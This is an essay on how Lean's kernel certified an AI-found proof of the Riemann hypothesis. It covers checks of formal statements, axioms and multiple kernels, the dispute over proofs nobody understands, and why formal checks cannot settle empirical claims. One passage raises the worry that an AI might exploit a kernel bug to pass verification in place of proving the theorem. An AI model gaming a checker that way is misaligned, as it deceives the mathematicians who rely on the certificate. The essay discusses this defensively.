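Most claims in biology or social science come with some track record, some explanation and some testing, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to their acceptance. In mathematics, a claim can be accepted on testing alone. In November 2026, experts accepted an AI-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day because it had passed a check by computer. They did not rely on the AI system's reputation, and they could not yet explain how the proof worked.

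### What Lean checks

A formal proof includes every step, even those that an ordinary proof leaves for experts to fill in, so a computer can check it down to the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) estimates that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

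Lean, the language mathematicians use most for such proofs, treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If someone gives this function a proof of something slightly different from A, Lean rejects the step.

A small program called the kernel makes these checks. Lecture notes from MIT call everything else, including code written by language models, "untrusted search". A mistake there should only produce something the kernel rejects, so the kernel checks a proof from Claude the same way as one from a famous professor.

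Checking a proof with a proof assistant's kernel is, in Mayo's sense, an extremely severe test for invalid steps, because the kernel would almost certainly reject a proof that contained one. The check cannot show that the formal statement matches what its author meant, that the proof starts from acceptable axioms, or that the kernel has no bugs. People have to examine those separately.

### The Riemann hypothesis

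The zeros of the zeta function (the inputs where it equals 0) help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero has a real part of 1/2, except the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Computers had already confirmed this for more than ten trillion zeros. In Popper's terms the hypothesis was well corroborated, but mathematicians did not count it as a theorem, because a proof must cover every zero and patterns in number theory can hold in a very large number of cases and then fail. For example, one standard estimate of the number of primes is too high in every case anyone has calculated, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it must sometimes be too low.

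Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper in English, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the whole library without errors. They followed four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena.

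### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this error, since nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a mistake in a definition means that the objects in the theorem do not exist, any statement about them is trivially true, and Lean will accept the proof.

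The remedy is for someone who knows both Lean and the subject to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement.

Checking the formal statement is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification in 2026, and its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones, and describes the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement as the best evidence that it is right. This is an argument from severity, since a wrong definition would probably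 have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

Readers can also assume that Lean code proves more than it does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

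### Axioms and bugs

Anyone can add the Riemann hypothesis to a Lean file as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean also lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A single command exposes both by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list includes any "sorry" in the proof or in any result it relies on. Lean's manual, *The Lean Language Reference*, names three standard axioms that readers can expect to see. One of them allows a proof to choose an element from any nonempty collection.

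Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the five theorems in Alpöge's library depend on only those three. The theorems cover the Riemann Hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

A bug in the kernel would be more serious, since it could let a false theorem through. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that discoveries of such bugs spiked briefly in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. Lean's manual nevertheless advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs like the work of someone trying to cheat.

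One protection is to export the proof as plain data, which cannot interfere with the computer, and run it through several checkers that different people wrote in different programming languages. A bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. The Riemann proof also passed two checkers, con-leche and con-ron, that come with a formal proof that they never accept a false theorem. That guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians do.

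Rubinstein used Claude Code to run his checks, although Claude had also helped find the proof. This matters much less than if Claude had judged the proof itself, because the kernel gives the same result whoever runs it. Rubinstein published the scripts, and others, including Andrew Sutherland at MIT, ran their own checks and got the same result.

### Shorter proofs and simpler checks

Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It proves the same five theorems and is less than half a percent as long as the original. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run on Rubinstein's computers.

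Some AI-made results need no proof assistant. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, meaning another polynomial map that reverses it, if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. This determinant describes how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. By July 2026, people using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. To confirm it, one can calculate the determinant and show that the map sends two different points to the same place, so no map can reverse it. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

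The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows that a result can be both certified and understood. The conjecture implies that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) reports that an AI system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

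All three results are equally settled. A mathematician can use any of them as a step in another proof with the same confidence, whether or not anyone can explain it.

### What is missing without an explanation

The original Riemann proof was never meant for readers. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a post in which Alpöge wrote of the proof, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end." Deutsch's standard is that the details of a good explanation are hard to change. The proof is valid, but it is a very poor explanation by that standard because someone could replace its 17 million lines with 76,000.

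Someone with only the certificate knows that five theorems are true, but not which idea is most important to the proof, whether that idea would also work for other functions, or what other problems it might solve. Rubinstein has started a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the announcement, it had reached 265 pages. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not yet prove any of them outright. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

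Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had raised the problem two months before the proof appeared, in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark and describe solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified, taught and applied elsewhere. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers could damage this process.

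The Riemann hypothesis may be a case where solving a problem was a poor proxy for finding new ideas. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because they expected a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that mathematicians have so far seen no sign of a new type of mathematics in the proof. Zador is not a mathematician, and experts may still find new ideas in the proof, but they can no longer infer such ideas from the solution alone.

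The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and want proofs to be intelligible and shareable. They argue that a proof is special because, in principle, a person can go back and check it alone, without taking anyone's word. Someone who runs Lean on the Riemann proof relies on a program instead, and someone without a powerful computer relies on other people's reports of what the program did. (Duede's earlier argument, that it often does not matter how an AI system found a result, concerned discovery and left the justification to people.)

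They are right that something is missing, but "empty" is too strong. Hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and mathematicians can now treat those consequences as proven, even before anyone explains the proof.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, similarly argues in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, is too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen also holds that a mathematical truth can be worth discovering even if people cannot understand it. However, human authors understood each part of the classification proof when they wrote it, while parts of an AI-made proof may never have had a human reader. That makes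 the ideas in the AI-made proof harder to reuse, but it is no reason to doubt the theorem.

Some mathematicians value solving problems more than understanding. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes a spectrum from people who want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to people who want to understand and value problems as a means to that. Gowers, who is also a Fields medallist, does not think either attitude is wrong.

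Truth and understanding are therefore separate goods, and mathematicians can accept a theorem now and spend years working out why it holds. The declaration does not deny this, but it expresses concern about what mathematicians will learn, and whether anyone will still do the slow work of explaining results once AI systems supply the answers.

### Why Lean cannot certify a drug

Lean can certify claims about anything that people can define completely, including some software. Slides from Lean (2026) describe an AI system that converted zlib, a program for compressing files, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. But a proof applies only to the definitions it uses, which may not match the real world. OpenAI's computer-checked Navier-Stokes result of September 2026 shows that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down under certain outside forces.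 It does not show that the flow of water in a pipe can do the same, because the equations treat water as continuous, while real water consists of molecules.

In the imaginary gene trial, 56 of 100 carriers and 40 of 100 non-carriers improved. Lean could certify that the standard comparison of these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.02. If the laboratory had swapped the two groups' labels, the proof would still be valid, but the conclusion about the gene would be backwards. A formal check of a paper's arithmetic could also succeed if the data were invented.

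Lean can also accept an argument that overlooks an alternative explanation. Suppose an AI scientist argues that only the gene or the dose could have caused the difference between the groups, that everyone received the same dose, and that the gene must therefore be the cause. Lean would accept this argument because the conclusion follows from the premises. But if the carriers were younger and younger patients respond better, the first premise is false. Lean can list the premises but cannot detect that the first one omits age. For the Riemann hypothesis, the list contained three axioms that mathematicians had accepted long before, whereas the premises about the drug still have to be established.

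A formal check therefore makes an empirical test more severe only by ruling out mistakes in the reasoning and calculations. The rest of the severity has to come from new measurements and from people or AI systems looking for causes that nobody has considered.

Before anyone could explain how aspirin worked, doctors had evidence only about the kinds of patients and effects already studied. Doctors gave it to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can be fatal. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, would cover every zero, including those that nobody will ever calculate.
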